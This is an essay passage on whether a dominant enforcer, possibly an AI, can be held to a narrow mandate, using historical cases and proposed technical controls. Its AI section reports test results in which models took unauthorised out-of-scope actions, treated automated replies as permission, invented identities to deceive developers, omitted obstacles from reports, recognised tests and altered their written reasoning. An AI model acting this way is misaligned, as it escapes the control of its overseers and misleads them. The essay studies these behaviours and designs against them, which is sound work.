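Scher and colleagues want to ban research partly to avoid monitoring everyone's computers. Even if the ban works, the enforcer must watch tens of thousands of specialists indefinitely. If it fails, the enforcer may have to watch billions of devices or accept that somebody will break the rule. Plan A depends on people learning to build superintelligence safely before they face that choice, and on the two governments limiting how fast algorithms improve in the meantime. Neither plan offers a way to control superintelligence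 forever by watching data centres alone.

### What would have to be true about attack and defence

Whether ground rules need an enforcer this powerful is largely a factual question, and a few findings would mostly settle it.

The power needed to enforce the shortest workable list of rules depends partly on how hard the worst weapons are to make. Deudney proposes controlling materials instead of people, but this works only while those weapons need rare materials or equipment.

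The power needed also depends on whether defences of the kind Buterin favours can make an attack survivable. Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes when people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. An enforcer that misses one attempt in ten might then be good enough. Scher and colleagues, however, think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. This is hard to test in advance, but a single such technology would prove them right. They also think that attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defence eventually wins.

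For AI, the most useful question to answer might be whether a large, well-supervised system can reliably stop a small rogue one. Suppose defenders have a million chips and a secret project has sixteen. If the defenders' AI can detect and defeat whatever those sixteen chips produce, the enforcer can ignore small clusters even after algorithms improve. But if a small superintelligence could design a germ that no amount of computing can stop in time, the enforcer can't ignore any cluster of that size. Plan A predicts that a secret project on smuggled chips will fall behind the open ones, which is reassuring only if a project that has fallen behind can't do catastrophic damage.

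Researchers could begin to answer some of these questions now by measuring how cheaply small teams can reproduce the abilities of the largest models, or how quickly a city could detect and contain a harmless test organism. Other answers may come only after somebody has built the weapon. If a community waits for those answers, its enforcer may turn out to be much too weak. Building a stronger enforcer first avoids that risk, but the community may then be unable to get rid of a power it didn't need.

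## Whether past enforcers kept to short mandates

According to step 4, a community that builds a strong enforcer before it knows whether it needs one will eventually fail to keep that enforcer to its task. No worldwide enforcer has ever existed to test this against, but many smaller ones began with a short list of duties.

An enforcer's work can grow in two ways. The enforcer may start doing things that nobody authorised, which is the kind of mandate creep that step 4 predicts, or the people it governs may openly decide to give it more to do. A founder who wanted the rules to stay minimal for ever would dislike both, but in the second case the enforcer has done what it was told. Many real cases fall in between, usually because a court or committee interpreted the original wording broadly.

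### The United States and the commerce clause

The United States Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and the Tenth Amendment (1791) leaves everything else to the states or the people. One of the listed powers is to regulate commerce "among the several States".

For a long time the Supreme Court read the Constitution's commerce clause fairly narrowly. In 1895 it held that manufacturing was not commerce, and in 1918 it struck down a federal law against sending goods made with child labour across state lines. Congress responded in 1924 by proposing a constitutional amendment on child labour. Twenty-eight states eventually ratified it, eight fewer than it needed. In 1938 Congress passed another child labour law. The Court, which had several new justices, upheld it in 1941 by reading the clause more broadly, which gave the federal government a power it had failed to gain by amendment.

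*Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) went further. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a federal allotment of 11.1 acres for wheat and sowed 23. The government charged him a penalty of 49 cents a bushel on the extra 239 bushels, or $117.11. He meant to use much of the wheat on his own farm, as feed, flour and seed. The Court upheld the penalty unanimously. It reasoned that farmers who grow their own wheat buy less of it, and that if many of them did so, they would affect the national market. Under this reasoning, Congress can regulate almost any activity by counting the combined effect of everyone who does it.

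It is hard to call this simple creep, because most people probably wanted the federal government to have these powers. About four in five wheat farmers who voted in a 1941 national referendum approved the quotas, and President Roosevelt had carried 46 of the 48 states in 1936 while the Court was striking down his programmes. But a constitutional amendment would have required the consent of three quarters of the states, and that requirement existed to protect people who disagreed with the majority, such as Filburn.

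The Court later found some limits to the commerce power. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, the first time in nearly sixty years that it had held that a law exceeded that power. It did the same in 2000 to a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court. But in 2005 it let Congress ban Californians from growing cannabis at home for medical use, on much the same reasoning as in Filburn's case. In 2012, five justices agreed that the commerce clause does not let Congress make people buy health insurance, but a different majority upheld the penalty for not having insurance, treating it as a tax. These limits have removed little of what the federal government does.

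Canada developed in the opposite direction. Its founding act of 1867 was broader than the American text, giving the central parliament power over "trade and commerce" without restricting it to trade between provinces. But until 1949 the final court of appeal was a committee of the Privy Council in London, which read the clause narrowly and favoured the provinces in many disputes. Its judges belonged to neither the Canadian centre nor the provinces. One comparison can't prove that this explains the difference, but it fits the sceptics' point that an enforcer which judges its own mandate will tend to widen it.

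According to the Office of Management and Budget, federal spending was about 3% of the American economy in 1930, 43% in 1944 and 11% in 1948. In 2025 it was about 23%. Nearly half now goes on Social Security and health programmes, which Congress funds under the clause that had worried Brutus, the power to tax and spend for the general welfare.

The U.S. federal government had become dominant by 1865, after defeating eleven states that tried to leave the Union. Yet historians estimate that its peacetime spending was only 2% or 3% of the economy for most of the next sixty-five years. It grew when the Depression led the public to want help. If dominance alone made enforcers grow, that growth should have come sooner.

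Spending, however, is a poor measure of how an enforcer treated people who had no vote in the matter. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the Supreme Court considered a law that let federal courts try serious crimes committed by one Native American against another on a reservation. It found that the commerce clause did not justify the law but upheld it anyway, reasoning that the tribes were weak and depended on federal protection. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), it allowed Congress to override a treaty that required the consent of three quarters of the adult men before reservation land could be taken. These cases are more worrying than that of Filburn's wheat for anyone planning a settlement of many communities with their own customs, because the enforcer exceeded its listed powers against communities too weak to resist, at a time when its budget was tiny.

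### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). A war or depression makes people demand that the government act, and it takes on new powers and spends more. When the crisis passes, the government gives up some of those powers but remains larger than it would have been had it kept growing at its earlier rate. Higgs thought the lasting change was often in people's beliefs about what a government may do, so that they enter the next crisis with a different idea of what is normal.

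His evidence is strongest on powers. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for use in the First World War. In March 1933, in peacetime, Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country, and Congress approved the step a few days later. The Second World War turned the income tax from a tax on the well-off into one that most workers pay, as the number of taxpayers rose from about four million in 1939 to over forty million in 1945. Some New York apartments are still under rent controls that began as a wartime measure in 1943.

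The spending figures fit the theory less well. Spending in 1948 was about 11% of the economy, close to its 1940 level of about 10%, so the wartime expansion, the largest in American history, almost completely reversed. A defender of Higgs can point out that the 1940 figure was already three times that of 1930. The Korean War fits better, since spending rose from about 14% in 1951 to 20% in 1953 and has never returned to the 1951 level. But the Cold War continued after the fighting in Korea stopped, so spending may have stayed high because the threat continued rather than because of a ratchet.

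The pandemic is a more recent test. Government spending rose from about 21% of the economy in 2019 to 31% in 2020, then fell to about 23% by 2025. Higher interest payments on the national debt account for well over half of the remaining increase. Some of that interest is a lasting cost of the crisis, but it doesn't give the government new power over anyone.

Sweden is hard to explain with any theory of government growth that relies mainly on war. It fought in neither world war, yet it built one of the largest governments in the world, mostly by votes in ordinary times. Higgs's mechanism still seems real, but it explains particular laws better than it explains the overall size of governments. The greatest danger to an archipelago is probably a power that UniGov acquires in one emergency and uses in an unrelated one, as happened with the 1917 act.

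### The Security Council and threats to the peace

The United Nations Charter (1945) comes closer than the American constitution to a ban on conquest backed by an enforcer. Article 2 forbids states from using force against one another and bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. The exception is enforcement by the Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council decides for itself when there is one.

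Until 1990 the Council used this power sparingly, imposing mandatory sanctions on only two governments, those of Rhodesia and South Africa. After the Cold War, its permanent members blocked one another less often, and the Council began to use the power more widely without any amendment to the Charter. It started to find threats to the peace inside countries. In 1992 it determined that the scale of the human tragedy in Somalia was such a threat, and authorised force to deliver aid. In 1993 it set up a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia. In 1994 it authorised an invasion of Haiti to restore an elected president. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state in the world to pass laws against financing terrorism, which is closer to legislating than to policing.

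The Council's members did, however, authorise each expansion of the mandate by vote, and any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it. Weaker states had less say, although many of them also wanted the Council to respond to massacres and famines.

On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached Benghazi in Libya, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. The resolution let states take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. NATO's air campaign stopped the advance, then continued for seven months until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. NATO governments argued that civilians would be in danger as long as he ruled. In 2016 the British House of Commons' Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that a limited intervention to protect civilians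 had drifted into a policy of regime change.

Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution, but once it had passed they could not end it. It had no expiry date, and the Council could revoke it only by passing another resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. The enforcing states therefore decided when to stop. The Council can avoid this by authorising force for a fixed time, as it has done with the European force in Bosnia, whose mandate it has renewed a year at a time since 2004.

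The abstainers' only remaining remedy was to refuse next time. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, and the Russian ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. The Council has no army of its own and can't act against a permanent member, so it isn't dominant in the sense of step 2. Its mandate grew while the strongest states agreed and largely stopped growing when they disagreed. This dependence on their agreement protects the strong states well, but it did nothing for Libyans who wanted the bombing to stop or for Syrians who wanted help.

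### Inspectors without soldiers

International inspectors have much narrower jobs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In practice, its inspectors mostly checked material that governments had declared, at places they had named. Iraq passed these inspections through the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much stronger powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in buildings on a site the agency had regularly visited.

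In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining, making centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. The protocol also bars the agency from mechanically verifying all this information, and lets countries protect commercial secrets during a visit. Each country decides whether to join, and more than 140 have done so.

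This was a large increase in power, but hardly mandate creep. The inspection system had failed at its original task, its members saw why, and each one that joined agreed to closer inspection. The agency also cannot force its way into a site. When North Korea refused it access to two suspicious sites in 1993, it could only report the refusal to the Security Council. The agency kept to its mandate, but the rule failed when North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

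The inspectors who went to Iraq after the war worked for a different body, the UN Special Commission, which the Security Council created to disarm Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid documents and equipment from them, and from 1996 the commission listened to Iraqi radio traffic to find out where Iraq was moving them. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post*, citing officials and documents, that American intelligence had for three years used the commission's teams as cover, without the commission's knowledge, to place agents and equipment that eavesdropped on the Iraqi military. American officials acknowledged helping the commission with intelligence but denied trying to use the commission to bring down Iraq's government.

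The units that hid Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepts could locate a missile file or the president. This is a clear example of Coyne's worry about the tools of protection. The problem arose because the commission depended on governments for staff and technology, and at least one of them had another use for both. The commission's written mandate never changed, and its leaders may not have known about this other use. When the Council replaced the commission in December 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees, whereas governments had lent and paid most of the old ones.

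Inspectors in Antarctica have stayed closer to their original task. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans nuclear explosions there. Article VII lets each of the main parties send observers anywhere in Antarctica at any time. Governments have used this right for over sixty years to inspect one another's research stations and report on them. They widened the task once, in a 1991 protocol that added environmental protection and that all the main parties accepted.

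The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons enforces a 1993 convention that now has 193 members. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, over 72,000 tonnes. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has. Even so, the organisation's mandate has grown. It used to report whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it assign blame, over the objections of Russia, which said this was the Security Council's job.

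These bodies probably stayed narrow partly because they command no force. An inspector whom the host can throw out has reason not to provoke him. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Security Council has no army either and it expanded its role a great deal. Antarctica also has almost no population, and its treaty bans commercial mining, so nobody has had much to gain by misusing the inspections. The chemical inspectorate has a technical task that most members want done and little to offer a coalition looking for favours.

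In 478 BC, Greek cities formed a league under Athens to continue the war against Persia. Each owed ships or money, and most came to prefer paying. Thucydides, the Athenian historian, observed that Athens built up its navy with their contributions while they became unable to fight. When Naxos tried to leave, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Athens kept collecting the money after the fighting with Persia ended, and spent some of it on its own buildings. In the terms of the argument, the allies funded the rise in *e* and let *r* fall. An archipelago whose members give UniGov money instead of crews and ships would repeat their mistake.

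### Expiry dates and Section 702

A founder could try to prevent creep by giving every power an expiry date. The enforcer would then have to justify itself regularly, and any power the members didn't renew would end. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act provides an eighteen-year test of this idea, because it has had an expiry date since its creation.

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the executive had been spying on people in the United States for their political views. The act required the government to get an order from a special court for each target. After September 2001, the administration of George W. Bush collected international communications in bulk without following this procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing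 America Act* (2025) recounts. The programme became public in 2005. When the court insisted on approving each target, the administration asked Congress for a new law and got one. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, and the court approves only the general procedures, once a year. The agencies had exceeded their mandate, and Congress then expanded it to cover much of what they had been doing.

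| When Congress acted | New expiry | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | February 2008 | Temporary law, without an order for each target |
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Section 702 created |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Nothing |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Rules for searching the data; some limits on FBI searches; a general bar, with exceptions, on collecting messages that merely mention a target |
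| December 2023 | April 2024 | Nothing |
| April 2024 | April 2026 | Added drug trafficking, more kinds of company and the vetting of foreign travellers; tightened FBI searches; removed the exceptions to the 2018 bar |
| April 2026, twice | 30 April, then 12 June 2026 | Nothing |

The deadlines made Congress bargain, and the 2018 and 2024 renewals contain real restrictions. But the deadlines also gave the agencies a chance to ask for more power. In 2023 an appeals court rejected the government's argument that a certain company had to hand over data. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Congress responded in the 2024 renewal by widening the definition of companies that must comply.

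The number of targets also kept growing, from an estimated 129,080 in 2017 (HSToday, *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*) to an official estimate of 349,823 in 2025 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). But FBI searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The deadline can't fully explain that fall, because the 2024 law codified approval procedures that the FBI already had. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the figures show.

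Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, though Congress had not concluded that the country could do without it. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) explains that Democrats opposed an extension in the final weeks because they objected to the person President Trump had chosen to run the intelligence agencies. The House had passed a renewal to 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up.

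Collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a transition rule under which existing court authorisations remain valid until they run out, and the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. The agencies can therefore carry on until about 17 March 2027. In November the Director of National Intelligence testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

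In early December 2026, Congress had still not renewed the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that the law's supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill before a new majority, which would probably demand reforms, took office in January. Opponents wanted a separate vote on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. If nothing passed, the government would generally need an individual order for each target again. Two senior senators had already asked the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

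An expiry date works only if someone outside the enforcer is willing to let the power lapse and the enforcer cannot continue without it. The second condition holds here partly because the agencies need private companies to hand over the data. The Director warned in November that companies might refuse if the law stayed lapsed. A UniGov that collected all its data with its own sensors would not need their cooperation.

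Other American deadlines show how much the first condition matters. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and Congress has renewed the funding for over two centuries without the army ever being at serious risk. By contrast, Congress let Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapse in 2020. The government had used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which a leak revealed in 2013, and Congress ended that bulk collection in 2015, when the section was due to expire. By 2020 the agencies had found the call records of little use and had stopped collecting them, so they had less reason to fight for the section.

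### Two studies of written limits

For national constitutions, at least, larger samples can supplement individual cases. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on some 900 constitutions adopted since 1789. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to relate each constitution's lifespan to its design and to shocks such as wars and coups. Half of constitutions were expected to end within about 19 years. If that rate stayed constant as constitutions aged, about one in forty would last 100 years.

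In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer when more groups take part in making them, when they are detailed, and when they are reasonably easy to amend. The last finding is a problem for founders who want to fix a short mandate permanently. If the charter is too rigid, people may eventually throw it out, and if it is flexible, de Jasay's coalitions can use that flexibility to expand the mandate. A constitution can also last while the government exceeds its intended limits. The American constitution is among the oldest, yet the Supreme Court let the federal government penalise Filburn for exceeding his wheat quota, even though the extra wheat was for use on his own farm.

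In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg examined whether governments obey written limits. They compared the rights in the constitutions of about 190 countries since the Second World War with measures of how governments behaved, and also used surveys and case studies. Constitutional protection made little measurable difference for rights that people exercise alone, such as free speech and freedom from torture. But governments tended to behave better where constitutions protected rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to form political parties and trade unions and to practise a religion together.

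Chilton and Versteeg attribute this to who defends each right. A union has members, money and a strong reason to resist a government that tries to abolish it, whereas a person who has been silenced usually has none of these. Chilton and Versteeg can't rule out that countries with strong unions are just more likely to write union rights into their constitutions. But their explanation fits Weingast's model of joint resistance, and it suggests some ground rules would be much safer than others. A rule that UniGov must leave the communities alone protects organised groups that can fight for it. People use the right to leave one at a time, often when their own community wants them to stay, so it is the kind of right that tends not to be upheld in practice.

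### The limits of hand-picked cases

People remember enforcers that overreached. Few historians would study a body that spent a century inspecting grain scales and did nothing else. People also overlook enforcers that were too weak. Under the Articles of Confederation, the American central government could not tax, and the states replaced it after eight years. The League of Nations never stopped a great power. If weak enforcers with short mandates fail and strong ones expand, a list of the survivors will make expansion look more certain than it was.

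Even if every past enforcer studied here had outgrown its mandate, that would not fully prove step 4. If only 74% of dominant enforcers outgrew their mandates, a random sample of ten would still consist entirely of ones that did about one time in twenty. The cases here are not a random sample, and they are not independent, because the United States was involved in most of the modern ones. Two fair-minded people could also score a case like Filburn's differently.

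A better study would begin with a complete set of cases, such as every league, federation and treaty body founded since 1800 with a written list of powers. Before looking at what happened, the researchers would record how strong each one was compared with its members and who judged disputes about its mandate. People who did not know the hypothesis would then decide which later acts exceeded the text and which of those the members had approved. That could show whether dominance makes an enforcer more likely to exceed its mandate, and how much an outside judge helps prevent this. Founders would still learn little about an enforcer that needs no soldiers, taxes or phone companies, since every enforcer in the study would have needed other people to cooperate.

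## Whether technical limits can hold an AI enforcer to its mandate

An AI enforcer might not need soldiers, taxes or phone companies, but people could test it before giving it any power, which nobody could do with ancient Athens or the Security Council. They could also build limits into its software and chips. No night-watchman AI exists to test yet, but developers already give AI systems tasks with a defined scope and record whether the systems stay within it.

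### Whether current systems stay within their scope

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling users accurately what it had done (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

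According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it remains difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its scope. The designers of an enforcer would have the same problem. An enforcer must be able to get past obstacles such as a locked laboratory door to be useful, but if it is trained to get past every obstacle, it may come to treat its mandate as one of them.

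The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found similar behaviour in the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave it security work in a simulation, with a limited set of permitted targets, and counted how often it attacked other software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, and the attacks could not reach any real system.

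GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, because the action seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. When AISI told it that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

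Other models have also overstepped, including outside simulations. In July, AISI said that every model it tested had at least sometimes attempted prohibited or out-of-scope actions in its security evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separately, AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, again without its classifiers.

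OpenAI's own tests gave a very different result. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI reports that without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

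Both sets of results could be accurate. Developers can train a model to avoid a failure they have already seen, but it may still fail in a setting they didn't think of. AISI calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

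Even a perfect test score proves little about rare failures. If a model passes 300 independent tests, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. If an enforcer makes a million decisions a year, its makers would need about three million tests without a failure to be equally confident that it will overstep its mandate less than once a year on average. The tests would also have to resemble the situations it later meets.

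OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Its system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test. AISI considers such awareness the main limitation of its results, which could be distorted in either direction. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might attack because it thinks nobody will get hurt, or behave well because it thinks somebody is probably watching.

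Researchers can look for such thoughts in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this method is becoming less dependable. When OpenAI instructed models to alter their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time on chains of moderate length, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Financial Express reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks came with no written reasoning.

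All this evidence comes from general-purpose commercial models, often with their safeguards off. A purpose-built enforcer with decades of research behind it might be far more reliable. But the tests undermine the assumption that a machine able to understand its mandate will keep to it, since GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limit it was crossing. OpenAI evidently doesn't rely on that assumption. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. Reducing a system's capacity in this way is a good precaution during training, but it is hardly an option for an enforcer that has to stop invasions.

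Later systems will probably also be better at defeating limits that people impose from outside. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer Astra model typically needed about 15 hours and $168. The network was small, had no human defenders, and lacked some common protections. The models were told to attack, so the test gives no evidence that they would do so unasked. Still, any technical limit on an enforcer would have to withstand a system at least this capable.

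### Structured transparency

For the strong guarantees it wants from its nightwatchmen, Forethought refers to proposals for structured transparency, in which the enforcer learns only whether a prohibited act is occurring. For example, UniGov might put a sealed device in every laboratory that examines orders, samples and notebooks on the spot and deletes what it has read. The device would send UniGov one word a day, "clear" or "alarm", so UniGov would never find out who works there or what they are studying.

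This would block much of the growth that worried Coyne, in which the state's tools for protecting people can also be used against them. Officials can't search an archive of private letters for dissidents if no archive exists, and a later government can't apply a new rule to records that were never kept.

The arrangement's safety depends on what the device checks for. Whoever controls its software could replace "Is anyone making a plague?" with "Is anyone printing leaflets?" without changing the hardware. The communities would therefore need to control the list of questions, perhaps by requiring several communities to approve every update. They would also need to limit how many questions UniGov may ask, because answers that are harmless separately can be revealing together, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one person out of a million.

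Secrecy also makes the enforcer harder to check. If the device reports only "alarm", nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether UniGov had a good reason to close it. Rost had the same worry about a superintelligent inspector. As a compromise, the device could keep a sealed record for a week, which a court could open only after an alarm. With 10,000 laboratories and one false alarm a year in 2% of them, the court would read the records of about 200 innocent laboratories each year, and the other 9,800 would keep their privacy.

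None of this limits force. A UniGov that knew nothing at all about the islands could still sink their ships.

### Separating detection, judgement and force

An enforcer that decides for itself when action is justified will tend to widen its mandate. To prevent this, a designer could divide the work among three systems. One watches the laboratories, a second decides whether an alarm justifies action, and a third can close a laboratory only when the second orders it to.

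*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar division for a hypothetical AGI project under direct US government control. One group would estimate the risks and a separate group would manage them. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve key decisions such as training a new model or expanding a system's permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. The board's control over permissions is the most useful part for an AI enforcer, because the people running the enforcer could not expand its powers on their own.

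De Jasay would object that whoever has the weapons can ignore everyone else. But engineers could build weapons that don't work without a code from somebody outside the enforcer, an option Madison didn't have.

Suppose UniGov's fleet can't leave port until enough of five keyholders from different islands approve. Each has a 10% chance of backing an abuse and a 10% chance of refusing a proper action, and they decide independently. If *p* is the chance that one keyholder errs, the chance that at least three of the five do is

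10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵,

which is about 0.9% when *p* is 0.1. A rule that requires three approvals therefore lets through 0.9% of abuses and blocks 0.9% of proper actions. If all five must approve, only 0.001% of abuses get through, but a single refusal is enough to stop the fleet, so the rule blocks 41% of proper actions. An unanimous rule might suit a decision that can wait, such as giving UniGov a new power. It would be a poor way to respond to an invasion.

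These figures depend heavily on the keyholders making errors independently. If all five follow the advice of the same AI model, they act as one, and both error rates return to 10% under either rule. A milder case is more realistic, such as one where half of each keyholder's risk of error comes from something that sways all five at once and the rest is independent.

| Approvals needed | Abuse goes through: independent errors | Abuse goes through: partly shared errors | Proper action blocked: independent errors | Proper action blocked: partly shared errors |
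|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% | 28% |

If the five keyholders' errors are partly shared, requiring unanimity is barely safer against abuse than requiring a majority, yet it still blocks more than a quarter of proper actions. Adding keyholders wouldn't help much either. The founders would do better to look for anything that could mislead all five at once.

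If the detection system reports a weapon that doesn't exist, five honest keyholders may all approve an attack on an innocent island. GPT-6 Astra behaved in roughly this way in AISI's simulations, where it invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments against accurate security reviews. The keyholders would need evidence from more than one source, such as human inspectors or a detector built by another company.

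They would also need time to consider it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, that cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. Even that speed would be little help against a weapon that does its damage in an hour. The founders could let the enforcer act alone for a day and seek approval afterwards, but if the enforcer were itself the attacker, it could do a great deal of damage in that day.

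### A pause that stops every large chip

Buterin's last resort against dangerous AI, a temporary pause on hardware, would stop all large AI chips or none. For example, every such chip could need a new signed permission each week to keep running, with the same permission working for all of them. Withholding it would stop every chip, so the signers could not switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running.

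A single permission for everyone's chips protects against favouritism. A body that licensed chips one by one could turn off a disobedient island's computers, and a coalition could use that power against whichever member it liked least. With a single permission, no member can vote to switch off another's chips without losing its own. The pause would also avoid some of the argument over interpretation, since the signers don't have to decide who deserves to keep computing.

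The same bluntness makes it useless against small abuses. If UniGov secretly opened a few thousand letters, the islands would hardly shut down every hospital, factory and bank that relied on AI. UniGov could therefore expand its powers a little at a time without provoking a pause. A pause would also harm some islands more than others, even though the rule is the same for all. An island that uses little AI would lose little, so it could threaten to withhold its signature whenever it wanted a favour.

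The pause creates another problem if the enforcer is itself an AI. If its chips stop too, the islands lose their protection during the pause, and anyone planning an attack would wait for one. If the founders exempt its chips, it becomes the only large AI still running, and the pause makes it stronger relative to everyone else. The pause therefore suits a world that has not yet built a dominant AI better than one that already depends on such an AI.

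The mechanism would also have to be in nearly every large chip. A factory that secretly left it out would gain most when everybody else's chips stopped. If better algorithms let dangerous systems run on small computers, stopping the large chips won't be enough.

### Automatic expiry

Designers could also make an enforcer's powers expire unless the communities renew them. A legal expiry date depends on officials and courts, and surveillance under Section 702 continued after its expiry date. A technical expiry might work without anyone's obedience if the enforcer's weapons required a new code every ten years, which a separate machine would release only after a vote. The AI Nanny's duty to hand over power after 200 years lacks this safeguard, because the Nanny would have to carry out the duty itself.

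Expiry is meant to prevent lock-in. A 1% yearly risk of an irreversible overstep comes to about 63% over a century. If a working expiry reversed nine oversteps in ten, the yearly risk of a permanent overstep would fall to 0.1%, and the risk over a century to about 10%. This assumes that whatever causes the overstep doesn't also disable the expiry. An enforcer determined to keep its power would disable it first, leaving the risk unchanged. Expiry therefore protects better against honest mistakes, or a mandate that has slowly become too broad, than against deliberate resistance.

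Even if the timer works, the communities may have to choose between renewing a flawed enforcer and having none when the date arrives. Most would probably renew, as Congress always does with the army's funding, but anyone planning a conquest would know in advance when protection might lapse. One remedy is to have two enforcers whose terms end in different years, so that the communities can let one lapse without losing all protection. They would then depend on the remaining enforcer to let a replacement start.

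### Formally verified remits

Testing covers only the situations somebody tried. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, so it could in principle replace millions of tests. Forethought wants each nightwatchman to enforce its code with 100% reliability. It concedes that nobody can achieve this today but thinks backups, error correction and formally verified software may make it possible.

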